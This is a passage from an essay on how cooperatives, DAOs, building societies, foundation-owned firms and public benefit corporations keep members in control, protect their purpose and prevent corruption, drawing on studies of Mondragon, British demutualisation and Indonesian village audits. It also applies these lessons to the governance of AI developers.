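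More recent figures look no better. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports Gini coefficients above 0.94 for voting power in every DAO it measured, and 0.99 for the exchange Uniswap, the naming service ENS and Compound. These figures are high partly because thousands of addresses hold almost no tokens, so the Nakamoto coefficient is a better measure of control. The 2022 study found votes slightly more equal among delegates than among token holders, but the 2025 study found that delegation made the inequality worse.

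Low participation adds to the concentration, as it does in electric cooperatives. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) examined ten DAOs and concluded that in many of them richer holders also voted more often. All these measurements are imperfect because they count addresses instead of people. One person may control several addresses, in which case power is more concentrated than it appears, or many people may keep their tokens at one exchange's address.

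Some AI networks use the same principle. Bittensor, for example, rewards people for supplying AI models and computing power, and gives participants influence according to the tokens they own or attract from others. The figures for lending and exchange services show that a handful of people can hold control even when tokens are spread among thousands, but they don't measure how concentrated control of any AI network is.

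### The degeneration thesis

Cooperatives avoid the sale of votes, but critics have long predicted that they would become undemocratic in another way. Beatrice Potter, later Beatrice Webb, studied British workers' production societies in 1891. She found that most had failed and the few survivors had moved away from democracy by hiring outsiders, giving managers more power or selling shares to investors. She and her husband Sidney later wrote that such "democracies of producers" turned into "associations of capitalists".

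This became known as the degeneration thesis. *Is There Life After Degeneration?* (Bretos, Errasti and Marcuello, 2019) sets out the three forms of degeneration that researchers now distinguish. In constitutional degeneration, the cooperative employs people who cannot become members. In organisational degeneration, members keep their votes but managers make the real decisions. In goal degeneration, the equivalent of mission drift, the cooperative puts profit and growth ahead of social aims.

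In 1984 the economist Avner Ben-Ner explained why members might bring about the constitutional kind themselves. Suppose that a cooperative has *n* workers, each of whom earns it an amount *v* after other costs. Of these workers, *m* are members and the rest are hired at a market wage *w*. The members share what is left after wages, so each receives

*w* + *n*(*v* − *w*) / *m*.

With 100 workers who each earn the cooperative €50,000, and a market wage of €35,000, members' incomes change as follows.

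| Members | Hired workers | Income per member (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 80 | 20 | 53,750 |
| 50 | 50 | 65,000 |
| 10 | 90 | 185,000 |

Whenever a member retires, the remaining members gain by replacing them with an employee who has no vote. After a generation, this can leave ten people owning a business that employs a hundred, even though no one was expelled and no rule was broken. The incentive exists only if *v* is greater than *w*, so we would expect successful cooperatives to be the ones that degenerate. If a cooperative earns less per worker than the market wage, its members would do better to recruit new members, who would share the shortfall.

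The sociologist Albert Meister had described the same decline as a series of stages. At first, enthusiastic founders decide everything together. If the business survives, it adopts conventional methods and some members lose interest. Elected representatives then replace direct democracy, and finally managers take full control.

### Mondragon's members and its other workers

Mondragon's growth seems to support Ben-Ner's argument. Non-members made up 14% of the group's workers in 1991 and 70.5% in 2007, according to figures that Bretos and colleagues cite. Until the 1980s, cooperatives that bought Basque firms made the firms' workers members. From the early 1990s they bought larger companies, first elsewhere in Spain and then abroad, and kept them as ordinary subsidiaries. The subsidiaries' workers had no share in ownership or profits and no vote in the parent cooperative.

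The proportion fell at Eroski, the group's supermarket chain and largest cooperative, according to *Managing and resisting 'degeneration' in employee-owned businesses* (Storey, Basterretxea and Salaman, 2014).

| Year | Full worker-members | Total workers | Members' share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6,321 | 18,188 | 34.8 |
| 2006 | 8,062 | 32,652 | 24.7 |
| 2007 | 8,177 | 50,558 | 16.2 |
| 2011 | 8,463 | 41,834 | 20.2 |

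Eroski had about a third more members in 2011 than in 2000, but only about one in eleven of the jobs it added came with full membership. In 2007, its workforce grew by almost 18,000 and its membership by 115. In Ben-Ner's model, hired workers gradually replace members who retire. Eroski's members instead kept their places while the cooperative added hired workers, mostly by buying other companies. In 2011, about 5,600 workers had partial ownership through a separate scheme, with much smaller stakes and fewer opportunities to take part in decisions than full members had.

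Members had reasons besides raising their own incomes for excluding the others. Managers told Bretos and colleagues that they had to grow to compete with multinational firms, and that foreign plants helped to protect jobs in the Basque Country. Many countries lacked suitable laws or any tradition of cooperatives. Interviewees also said that workers at foreign plants might vote to leave if the plants became cooperatives. By the time of the 2019 study, Mondragon had about 140 industrial subsidiaries in more than 20 countries, and none of the foreign ones had become a cooperative.

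Control also became less equal among members. At Eroski, any worker-member can stand for the governing council. Before 2012, five of the six representatives the workers elected were middle managers, and afterwards all six were shop managers. Interviewees said the complexity of the job discouraged others from standing and led members to choose managers, which is close to Michels's explanation. At one plant of Fagor Ederlan, a car-parts maker, a 2010 survey found that only 7% of members knew exactly what Mondragon's cooperative principles were, and that 23% of workers rated their own participation in the company at one out of ten.

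Even so, Bretos and colleagues reject the strongest version of the thesis. They found that none of the three large Mondragon industrial groups they studied had reached Meister's final stage, because elected bodies still formally made the major decisions.

### The failure of Fagor

Members' formal control did not save Fagor Electrodomésticos, a household-appliance maker that began in 1956 as Mondragon's first industrial cooperative. At one time it employed nearly 11,000 people at 18 plants in six countries. It borrowed heavily to expand, and in 2005 it bought Brandt, a French competitor, for €165 million. Spain's building boom ended in 2008, demand for appliances collapsed, and Fagor went bankrupt in 2013.

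Bretos and colleagues attribute Fagor's failure to market conditions. Fagor was smaller than its main competitors and made much of its output in high-wage countries. Many of its managers and members believed it would have closed sooner if it had not been a cooperative, because members had reasons to accept sacrifices. But Bretos and colleagues also describe poor communication between managers and members, and members who lacked the business skills to judge an international expansion and increasingly left decisions to managers. One worker said that after the foreign purchases, "decisions no longer depended on us".

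Basterretxea, Cornforth and Heras-Saizarbitoria (2020), in *Corporate governance as a key aspect in the failure of worker cooperatives*, give governance a larger role. They examine the limits of the assembly, the governing council and the social council in supervising managers, and how the cooperative model affected the speed and quality of decisions. The two accounts are compatible, since Fagor's expansion went badly in a shrinking market and its members had been in a poor position to question it beforehand. Without a similar company with better-informed owners for comparison, nobody can tell how much difference closer supervision would have made.

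Membership of the parent cooperative still mattered a great deal after Fagor's bankruptcy, because it carried a claim on the rest of the Mondragon group as well as a vote. Mondragon offered the roughly 1,900 members early retirement or jobs in other cooperatives. According to a summary by GEO, an online publication about cooperatives, the anthropologist Sharryn Kasmir distinguishes three classes of worker at Fagor, whose fortunes differed greatly after the failure.

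### Whether cooperatives can recover

Some researchers think that degeneration is a phase and that cooperatives can regenerate. Eric Batstone's 1983 study of French cooperatives, among the earliest evidence, found that democracy declined after the founding years and then revived. In *Patterns of Cooperative Management* (1995), Chris Cornforth studied four long-lasting British worker cooperatives. All had developed specialised jobs and new management structures as they grew, but he concluded that degeneration was not inevitable.

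According to GEO's summary, Cornforth worried less about managers than about informal elites, people who act as managers without the title and whom members therefore cannot hold to account. A cooperative that refuses on principle to appoint managers may be especially vulnerable to such elites. He recommended that cooperatives regularly review how well they work both as democracies and as businesses. Because he chose cooperatives that had lasted and succeeded, his study shows that recovery is possible but not how often it happens.

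Mondragon tried to restore members' control on a larger scale. In 2003 its congress acknowledged that democratic control had declined and set a target of at least 30% worker ownership in subsidiaries. Fagor Ederlan and Maier, which both make car parts, later turned some of their Spanish subsidiaries into cooperatives. Eroski converted two subsidiaries in 2012 and made 4,142 employees full members, which would have raised the members' share of its 2011 workforce from about 20% to 30%.

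Studies differ on how the 2008 financial crisis affected these efforts. Storey and colleagues found that Eroski's members had paid little attention while profits were high, and that losses made them want to attend meetings and question managers again. Bretos and colleagues found that the industrial cooperatives set reform aside during the crisis to focus on survival. Afterwards, a manager at the group's headquarters told them that spreading the cooperative model abroad was "no longer on the agenda".

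Both findings could be right if hard times affect the two kinds of degeneration differently. Members whose savings are at risk have a reason to use their votes, but they may be less willing to give votes to others. Eroski's conversions do not fit this explanation well, because they brought in thousands of new members during the crisis. Bretos and colleagues conclude that decline and recovery can continue side by side indefinitely, rather than one following the other.

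The evidence on recovery relies heavily on interviews with managers. Storey and colleagues interviewed 25 managers at the John Lewis Partnership, a British retailer that a trust owns on behalf of its staff, and eight at Eroski. Most said that democracy and commercial success supported each other. Yet John Lewis had cut the number of senior posts responsible for challenging management from five to one, and its staff magazines had become less critical. Shop workers might have given a different picture. Garcia and McLachlan, who study cooperatives in Brazil's landless workers' movement, say in *Worker cooperative ‘regeneration’* that there are still few detailed studies of recovery.

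### Rules that help members keep control

Rotation in office has the weakest evidence, although it addresses Michels's argument directly. If many members serve in turn, more of them learn to read the accounts and run meetings, and no one depends on a post for life. The printers' union changed leaders often, but through competitive elections rather than compulsory rotation. No study of the wikis, electric cooperatives or Mondragon isolates the effect of a rotation rule. Such a rule can also weaken members' control, because directors who leave after two years may never learn enough to challenge a long-serving chief executive.

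The evidence for organised opposition is stronger, though it comes from few examples. The typographers' two parties lasted for decades and gave members an alternative at every election. In electric cooperatives, even losing campaigns have led to changes. Jackson Energy banned proxy votes shortly after Wilson's defeat, and in 2013 a newcomer beat a sitting director there. A charter can stop a board from controlling nominations, voting unmarked proxies or keeping the membership list to itself, though it cannot create an opposition. Such rules impose little burden, and the Rappahannock election shows what can happen without one of them.

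Opponents also need information that does not come from the leaders. Fagor's members had the right to reject a risky strategy but not the means to assess it, and printers learned about their union from one another. Kauai's cooperative publishes an election guide and has an outside agency count the votes, and its average turnout of 31% between 2006 and 2011 was among the highest in the country. These cases all suggest that independent information helps members keep control, but the organisations also differed in many other ways. Members of an AI developer would need such information more than most, because few of them could judge the safety of a new model from a summary written by its makers.

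The evidence is strongest for obligatory membership, though on the narrower question of who gets a vote. Uruguay's tax limit on non-members and France's profit-sharing rule both make it less profitable to exclude workers, and most long-serving employees of French cooperatives are members. Mondragon's cooperatives could expand through subsidiaries whose workers were not members, and by 2007 fewer than a third of the group's workers were members. The countries differ in other ways, but the link between these rules and membership is hard to dispute because the rules act directly on the incentive to exclude workers in Ben-Ner's formula.

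Such rules do not ensure that members vote, and they cover only the people a cooperative employs. About 3,500 cleaners at John Lewis work for contractors and are not partners in the business. AI developers likewise buy much of their data labelling from outside firms. A cooperative could also replace retiring members with software without breaching a limit on hired workers. If the software cost less than a market wage, the remaining members would gain even more than in Ben-Ner's example.

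## Protection against sale and change of purpose

Members of a cooperative can vote to convert it into a company owned by shareholders, a step called demutualisation, and share out wealth that earlier members built up. An organisation is therefore most likely to drift from its purpose when the people who can change its rules also gain from the change.

### Why members vote to convert

Suppose a cooperative has 1,000 members and €100 million in reserves. If three quarters of the members vote to convert it, every member receives €100,000 but loses the benefits of membership, which are worth €6,000 a year to each member in higher pay or lower prices. At an interest rate of 5%, the members' choices compare as follows.

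| Years until the member leaves | Value of remaining a member (€) | Gain from converting (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26,000 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 46,300 | 53,700 |
| 20 | 74,800 | 25,200 |
| 40 | 103,000 | −3,000 |
| Never | 120,000 | −20,000 |

Anyone who expects to leave within 36 years is better off converting, so the vote would probably pass easily. Future members, who have no vote, would lose the benefits of membership.

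An asset lock removes members' financial reason to vote for a conversion without changing who votes. If the rules require the €100 million to go to another cooperative or a charity after a conversion, members give up €6,000 a year and receive nothing in return.

A cooperative that admits few of its workers is more tempting to break up because each member would receive a larger share. With 500 members, each would receive €200,000. If a cooperative had 1,000 members and another 1,000 could join just before the vote, each member's payment would fall from €100,000 to €50,000, and the newcomers would collect it without having contributed to the reserves.

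### Britain's building societies

Building societies take savings and lend money for homes, and they belong to their savers and borrowers. The earliest ones closed once every member had a house. Later societies continued indefinitely, and by the mid-1990s they had reportedly built up £16 billion in reserves. For most of that time, members had little access to the money. To dissolve a society voluntarily, they needed either the signatures of three quarters of the members, holding two thirds of the shares, or a three-quarters vote followed by a court-supervised winding-up (Cook, Deakin and Hughes, *Mutuality and Corporate Governance*, 2001).

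The Building Societies Act 1986 let a society transfer its business to a company. Borrowers had to approve by a simple majority, and savers by a three-quarters majority on a turnout of at least 20%, so 15% of savers could be enough to carry the savers' vote. The required turnout later rose to 50%, which raised that minimum to 37.5%. When the Act passed, most observers expected no more than a handful of conversions.

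Parliament had tried to keep out people who joined only for the money, so the Act allowed priority rights to shares in the new company only for people who had been members for two years. But when Abbey National, then the second-largest society, prepared to convert in 1989, a judge interpreted this rule so narrowly that newer members could also receive free shares.

The windfalls were large for ordinary savers. According to The Independent, Alliance & Leicester gave each of its 2.2 million members 250 shares, worth £1,355 in total, and nearly 900,000 investors in Northern Rock each received shares worth £2,315. Carpetbaggers, as they were known, began opening accounts at other societies, often with the minimum deposit of £100, in the hope of forcing a conversion. A payment like Northern Rock's would have been 23 times that deposit, and they could withdraw the deposit as well.

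Managers had their own reasons to convert. Until 1999 every conversion had the support of the society's board. When Lloyds Bank took over Cheltenham & Gloucester, the society's chief executive stood to receive share options worth four times his basic salary. The Act also protected newly converted companies from hostile takeovers for five years.

In April 1999, carpetbaggers won a vote at Bradford & Bingley against the board's advice. About 62% of all voters favoured conversion, although 60% of the borrowers who voted wanted to remain a mutual (an organisation owned by its customers). The result did not meet the legal requirements, but the board gave in and began the conversion itself. Campaigners had projected an average payment of £2,000, but members received shares worth £610 at the end of the first day's trading.

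### What became of the converted societies

Ten building societies gave up mutual ownership between 1989 and 2000. A list by the BSA, the sector's trade association, shows what happened to each.

| Society | How it left mutual ownership | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | Listed, 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | Lloyds took it over, 1995 | Its branches and accounts moved to TSB in 2013 |
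| National & Provincial | Abbey National took it over, 1996 | It stopped trading under its own name |
| Alliance & Leicester | Listed, 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| Halifax | Listed, 1997 | It merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001, and Lloyds took over the group in 2009 |
| Woolwich | Listed, 1997 | Barclays took it over in 2000 |
| Bristol & West | Bank of Ireland took it over, 1997 | Its savings business went to Britannia Building Society in 2005 |
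| Northern Rock | Listed, 1997 | The government nationalised it in 2008 |
| Birmingham Midshires | Halifax took it over, 1999 | It became a division of Bank of Scotland |
| Bradford & Bingley | Listed, 2000 | The government nationalised its mortgages in 2008, and Abbey took its savings accounts |

BSA's *Mergers and conversions* reports that none of the ten building societies that converted is still an independent bank. Four were taken over directly by other banks. Of the six that listed, Abbey National stayed independent longest, for 15 years. Prosser's newspaper column *Comeuppance for carpetbaggers* contrasts them with Nationwide, the largest society to stay mutual, whose members had voted against conversion. He says the old argument that conversion would give societies more flexible business models now "rings somewhat hollow".

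The table does not prove that conversion caused the failures of 2008, because banks with no mutual past also collapsed. Mutuals also lost their independence through mergers and takeovers, which helped to reduce the number of building societies from more than 2,200 in 1900 to 130 in 1988. But conversion gave societies new ways to lose their independence, because anyone could now buy their shares.

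The effect on customers is clearer. In 1999 the average gap between the rates building societies charged borrowers and paid savers was 1.55 percentage points, about half a point less than at large commercial lenders. A borrower with a £60,000 mortgage who bore that whole difference would pay an extra £300 a year, which would cancel out Alliance & Leicester's windfall in four and a half years. Cook and colleagues cite an estimate that the typical mortgage payer was worse off after four years. In two surveys of the 30 largest lenders in 1998, nine of the ten cheapest were building societies and nine of the ten most expensive were banks.

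The BSA and one of its member societies helped pay for the study by Cook and colleagues, which is a reason for some caution. The societies' main justification for converting, which several of them gave, was that they needed shareholders' capital to grow. But an analysts' report found that the societies that converted had more capital to begin with than those that stayed mutual, and that they tried to reduce it afterwards. The societies with the most wealth to distribute were therefore the most likely to convert. Larger societies had a stronger complaint, that the law limited which businesses they could enter, but Parliament could relax those limits without allowing conversion.

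### How the remaining societies defended themselves

The most common defence was the charitable assignment, which required new members to give any future windfall to charity. It left existing members' claims alone, so societies could adopt it without taking money from the people who already had votes. It also grew stronger with time. If new members who had signed the assignment replaced 5% of the membership each year, then after six years 26% of members would have nothing to gain from a conversion. That would be enough to defeat a three-quarters vote if everyone voted and these members all opposed it.

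Some boards also suspended suspected carpetbaggers or ruled their proposals invalid. The Building Societies Act 1997 let societies raise the number of members needed to put a resolution to the annual meeting. These measures protect mutual ownership, but a board can use the same powers against members who want to replace bad directors. Charitable assignment is safer because it removes the financial motive for converting and leaves members' other rights intact.

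### Locks and the ways around them

French law makes worker cooperatives' reserves indivisible. This is a stronger lock than one that exists only in a cooperative's charter, because members cannot repeal a law, although a legislature can still remove such a lock, as the UK Parliament did in 1986. Members can vote to delete a charter lock and then convert the cooperative, so the charter has to protect the lock itself, for example by requiring an outside body's consent to any change. A good lock also forbids special payments to managers, who may gain from a conversion even when members do not.

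Another method is to require a supermajority, such as three quarters of the votes, for a sale or a new purpose. This protects the purpose when a sizeable minority cares about it. It does little when nearly everyone stands to gain, as the members in the example do. Lawyers can also find ways around it. Variant describes how a Delaware court let The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, move its legal home to Nevada with a simple majority vote. Its charter required two thirds of the vote for some changes but did not mention moving the company's legal home.

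Under steward-ownership, people committed to a company's purpose, often its managers and staff, hold the votes and cannot sell them for personal profit. An outside foundation may hold a veto share, also called a golden share, which lets it block a sale or a change to these rules. If the stewards have 99% of the votes and the foundation has 1%, the foundation has no influence over decisions that need a simple majority. But a sale needs the consent of both, so each has half the voting power on that decision, as measured by the Banzhaf index.

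A veto is not secure if the company can remove the people who hold it. In 2025 Unilever moved Ben & Jerry's into a new ice cream company, Magnum, which decided that the brand's independent directors no longer qualified for their seats and removed them. Unilever had already overridden the directors in 2022, although Variant says their veto worked until Magnum removed them. The dispute was still in court when Variant wrote about it in 2026.

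None of these locks can stop staff from leaving. In 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI company that was a PBC with a stated aim of improving human well-being. Microsoft gained much of what a buyer would have wanted without buying the company, so a veto over a sale might never have applied. An AI developer could extend the veto to model licences and agreements to transfer groups of employees, but staff could still resign.

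### Companies owned by foundations

A founder can also protect a company by giving a controlling stake to a foundation. The founder cannot take the shares back, and under Danish law the foundation normally lasts unless it goes bankrupt. Its charter usually requires the board to preserve the company and spend any surplus dividends on good causes. Board members generally choose their successors. They receive fixed fees, so they gain no money from selling the company.

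Denmark has the most experience with this form. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations there control a quarter of the 100 largest companies and 70% of the stock market's value. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Carlsberg brewery since 1882.

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) tests supporters' claim that foundations are stable owners by comparing 394 Danish foundation-owned firms with tens of thousands of others from 2003 to 2012. The largest owner's stake varied less over the period at foundation-owned firms, where its standard deviation was 3.5 percentage points lower after adjusting for size, profitability and other differences. These firms also had less debt, with equity making up 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% at other firms.

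An estimated 30% of foundation-owned firms survived more than 40 years, compared with 10% of other firms. Part of this gap arises because founders often hand a company to a foundation only when it is about 30 years old, so companies that failed earlier never had the chance to join the foundation-owned group. But even among firms that reached 30, 80% of ordinary ones had gone by 60, compared with 30% of foundation-owned ones. Foundation-owned firms were also far larger, averaging 817 employees against 38, and the survival estimates do not adjust for size.

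In a separate test that did adjust for size and profitability, the odds that a firm would close or be absorbed into another company in a given year were about 36% lower for foundation-owned firms than for other firms. They were not significantly lower than for family-owned firms, so a committed owner may matter more than the foundation form. Thomsen and colleagues also warn that founders who already think long-term may be the ones who choose foundations.

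The studies reviewed in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) do not show that foundation-owned companies perform badly. Economists might expect them to, because their owners have no personal stake in profits and nobody can take the companies over.

| Foundation-owned firms studied | Period | Compared with other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms among Denmark's 300 largest non-financial companies | 1982–1992 | Similar returns and sales growth, steadier earnings |
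| 20 of 171 companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange | 1996–1999 | Similar profitability, share returns and Tobin's q |
| Danish and Swedish firms, compared with listed Nordic companies | 2003–2009 | Higher profitability if listed, lower if unlisted, slower growth in both cases |
| All Danish foundation-owned firms | 2000–2012 | Lower profitability on average, but higher among large firms, and slower sales growth |

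Large foundation-owned companies generally do well, but small ones do worse than their competitors. A foundation that refuses to give up any control makes it harder for its company to raise capital, which a young AI company needs more than an established brewer does.

Profitability does not show whether a company has kept its purpose. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned firms scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance measures. These scores are more relevant, but they depend heavily on what companies disclose, and a company can score well while neglecting the purpose in its charter.

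The law on foundation ownership differs widely between countries. Since 1969, American tax law has prevented private foundations from owning more than 20% of the voting shares in a business. The Hershey Company, a chocolate maker, is a rare exception. A trust that supports a school controls about 81% of the company's votes. In 2002 the trust tried to sell the company to diversify its investments, and Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop it. Variant cites this as one of two takeovers the trust blocked, but by Variant's own account the trust had wanted to sell. In 2016 Hershey's board rejected a $23 billion bid from Mondelez, another food company.

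Selling Hershey could have served the trust's purpose even if it ended the company's independence, because the school might have been safer if its wealth had not depended on one company. A founder who wants a foundation to protect both a cause and a company needs to state which takes priority.

### Enforcing a public benefit corporation's duties

PBC status leaves shareholders in control but changes what directors may do. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defence that the founders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising website, had used against eBay, a minority shareholder. Under the ruling, as Variant summarises it, directors of an ordinary company cannot protect its culture at shareholders' expense. A PBC's directors can give weight to such aims, but forcing them to do so is difficult.

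Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors meet their duty to balance profit and purpose if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Almost any considered decision passes this test. Suppose an AI company's board reads a report on a model's dangers, discusses it for an hour and releases the model to meet a revenue target. A court would probably not intervene, even if the judge would have chosen differently.

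Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to start. At the offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough, whereas 2% of the company would have cost around $30 billion. But shareholders can win only an order to change course, not damages, according to Variant, so few would have a financial reason to pay for a lawsuit.

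A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. It does not have to publish the report or have anyone check it unless its charter or bylaws require it. Variant found no case of a court holding a company to its mission in the 15 years since the first PBC statute. Only four listed Delaware PBCs had faced shareholder lawsuits, and none of those lawsuits were about the balance between profit and purpose.

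Vague purposes make enforcement harder still. The egg producer Vital Farms lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its public benefits, and a court would struggle to decide whether it had failed to do so. Variant suggests that an AI company should promise something testable, such as releasing its most advanced models only after a named safety evaluation. That would be easier to enforce, but the company might have to keep using the test after newer models had made it useless. A charter could avoid this by naming an independent body to choose the test.

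Shareholders can also remove a PBC's purpose by a simple majority unless the charter requires more. A 2024 study by Jens Dammann, which Variant cites, found that only four of the 19 PBCs on American stock markets required a larger vote to weaken their mission. Of the other 15, 13 required a larger vote to change other parts of their charters, so they knew how to add this protection. Anthropic's founders have a majority of the general vote, but a board mostly elected by the trust would first have to propose the change.

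xAI shows how quietly a company can abandon the form. It registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024. The Future of Life Institute, which compares AI companies' approaches to safety, still listed it as one in 2025. The institute notes that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, a power that Delaware law does not provide. This would help members of the public who cannot sue, but only if the official chose to act before the company gave up the status.

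If anyone affected by an AI company could sue over its decisions, competitors and political opponents could tie it up in court, and judges would have to weigh technical risks they are poorly placed to assess. These are reasons to limit who can sue, but a purpose that few people can enforce needs other protection, such as a trust, a veto share or a public regulator.

### The cost of permanent protection

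Any rule that prevents investors from replacing guardians protects bad guardians as well as good ones. Thomsen acknowledges that foundation-owned companies may pay too little attention to costs and that no takeover bid can remove a weak chief executive. An early study in his review found that these companies' performance relative to others declined with age. Hansmann and Thomsen write that foundation ownership in the Netherlands has often served to entrench managers or extend a family's control.

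Whoever can remove and replace the trustees effectively controls the organisation. If investors have that power, the trustees cannot resist them, and if only the trustees have it, nobody else can intervene if they become complacent. A charter could divide the power, for example by letting a court remove a trustee for neglect and having a university or scientific academy choose the replacement. There is precedent for an academy in this role, as the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation.

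However, outside appointment may not make a foundation better run. Thomsen reports no difference in performance between companies whose foundations had outside appointees and those whose foundations chose their own directors. If anything, the self-appointed boards did slightly better financially. This is little evidence of whether outside appointees are better at stopping a foundation from abandoning its purpose.

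Keeping the foundation's board separate from the company's may help more. Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 Danish foundation-owned firms and scored each foundation on how far its governance encouraged directors to judge the company as its founder would. Companies whose foundations scored higher performed better, possibly because managers find it harder to win over directors who keep some distance from them. OpenAI's Foundation has little of this separation, since most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

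Denmark combines foundation ownership with state supervision. The authority that oversees foundations can demand information, send in an outside auditor and replace a board, though it rarely does so. It must also approve changes to a charter and unusual business decisions that could endanger the foundation's purpose. The authority checks only whether a foundation obeys the law and its charter. This limit keeps politicians from running companies, but it also means the authority cannot remove directors merely for making poor business decisions.

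Purposes can become outdated too. An AI company may be founded to prevent one danger and find ten years later that another is more serious. A purpose broad enough to allow for this may be too vague to enforce. Founders can reduce the problem by protecting the assets more strictly than the purpose. If nobody can profit from changing the purpose, the charter can safely make it easier to change, perhaps by letting members and an outside body revise it together every ten years. Founders could also state in advance when the work will be finished and what should then happen to the assets, as the first building societies did, closing once they had housed their members.

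## Whether shared control prevents corruption

Corruption is possible even when nobody can sell an organisation or change its purpose. Managers can hire relatives, take payments from suppliers or claim false expenses. Supporters of shared control think that adding voters adds people who can notice and stop such abuse, while sceptics expect each voter to leave the job to someone else.

### Two opposite predictions

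Suppose each of *n* people has a 10% chance of checking an organisation's accounts in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one checks is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which rises quickly as the group grows.

Now suppose that checking costs a person an effort *c*, and that everyone gains *b* if anybody checks. Each person would prefer someone else to do the work, a problem that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. A person who checks gets *b* − *c* for certain. A person who doesn't check gets *b* unless all the others fail to check too. These choices are equally good when the chance that all the others fail is *c*/*b*. If everyone behaves alike, the chance that nobody checks is then

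(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

This rises with the size of the group. The table compares the two predictions when the cost of checking is half of what each person gains.

| People who could check | Chance that someone checks if each acts independently (%) | Chance that someone checks if each relies on the others (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 75 |
| 3 | 27 | 65 |
| 10 | 65 | 54 |
| 100 | Over 99.9 | 50 |

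The second column is too optimistic for most cooperatives, because each member's gain from catching theft also shrinks as the membership grows. A theft of €100,000 costs each member €10,000 in a cooperative of ten but only €100 in a cooperative of a thousand, and few people would spend a week reading invoices to recover €100. A paid auditor avoids this problem but may be corrupt too.

### Audits and meetings in 608 villages

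In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2006) tested both kinds of oversight in one experiment. It ran in 2003 and 2004 in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java that were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village received a public grant of about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget, and an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. The team had to explain its spending at three public meetings. Normally only 30 to 50 of the village's roughly 2,500 adults came, most of them from the village elite.

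Olken chose villages at random to receive extra oversight:

- In some villages, officials learned before building began that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect the project. Elsewhere the chance of an audit was about 4%. The auditors would present their findings at a village meeting.
- Some villages received 300 or 500 invitations to the public meetings. Villagers consider it rude to attend uninvited, and the village head could otherwise invite only supporters.
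- Some villages received the invitations together with anonymous comment forms. A member of the research team summarised the replies at each meeting.

The choice of villages for audits was separate from the choice for invitations and forms, so some villages had both kinds of oversight.

To measure theft, engineers dug ten samples from each road, estimated how much material the road contained and priced it at local suppliers' rates. They estimated wages from interviews with workers. Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost without theft. On average, villages reported about 24% more spending than the engineers could account for.

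Making an audit certain cut this missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from 27.7% to roughly 20%. One of Olken's statistical methods gave a reduction of only 4.8 points for the roads alone. Villages that the auditors had not yet visited improved as much as the others, so the threat of an audit was enough. Olken estimates that the audits' benefits were more than one and a half times their cost.

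Even with audits, a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, that did not prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, cutting missing spending there to about 6%. Officials probably feared an audit more when voters could soon act on its findings.

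Officials also seem to have switched to a form of corruption that the auditors did not check. When an audit was certain, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken says officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well, but he thinks favouritism is more likely.

The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting, or some 40%, and made discussion of corruption more common. Yet missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Missing wages fell by 14 to 19 points, but missing spending on materials, which were a much larger part of the cost, did not fall at all. Workers had a personal reason to ask about their own wages, whereas missing gravel cost each villager only a little, so no one had much reason to ask about it, as in the volunteer's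 dilemma.

The effect of the comment forms also depended on who handed them out. Sending forms home with schoolchildren cut missing spending by 5 to 9 percentage points, but having neighbourhood heads distribute them had no effect. The heads seem to have given them to friendly villagers, since the comments on their forms were more favourable even though more money was missing. A cooperative's board can weaken members' oversight in a similar way if it controls nominations or proxies.

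### When an audit replaces members' oversight

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) later drew a more favourable conclusion about participation from the same data in *Monitoring Corruption*. They found that wider participation cut missing spending by 8 to 10 points in villages that were not certain to be audited, and by almost nothing in villages that were. The table gives the averages for villages where schools distributed the invitations, with or without comment forms.

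| | Missing spending without a certain audit (%) | Missing spending with a certain audit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra invitations | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Invitations through schools | 21.2 | 20.1 |

Audits and villagers' participation each reduced missing spending by about a third, and combining them reduced it no further. Villagers were less likely to attend meetings, speak or raise problems when they knew auditors were coming. Gonzalez and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that people no longer believed their contribution would matter. They estimate that participation alone was almost three times as cost-effective as audits alone.

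This result is less certain than Olken's main finding about audits. Splitting the villages into smaller groups makes the averages less precise, and the benefit of participation depended on keeping village officials from handling the invitations. Still, the result suggests that members of a cooperative may stop asking their own questions once it hires an outside auditor.

### Community monitoring in Uganda

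The best-known evidence for grassroots oversight comes from an experiment in Uganda, described by Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson in *Power to the People* (2009). Villagers received information about their local clinic's performance, then met its staff and agreed on improvements. Fewer young children died, infants weighed more, and more people used the clinics and received vaccinations. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira reanalysed the data in *Power to the people?* and confirmed the original results.

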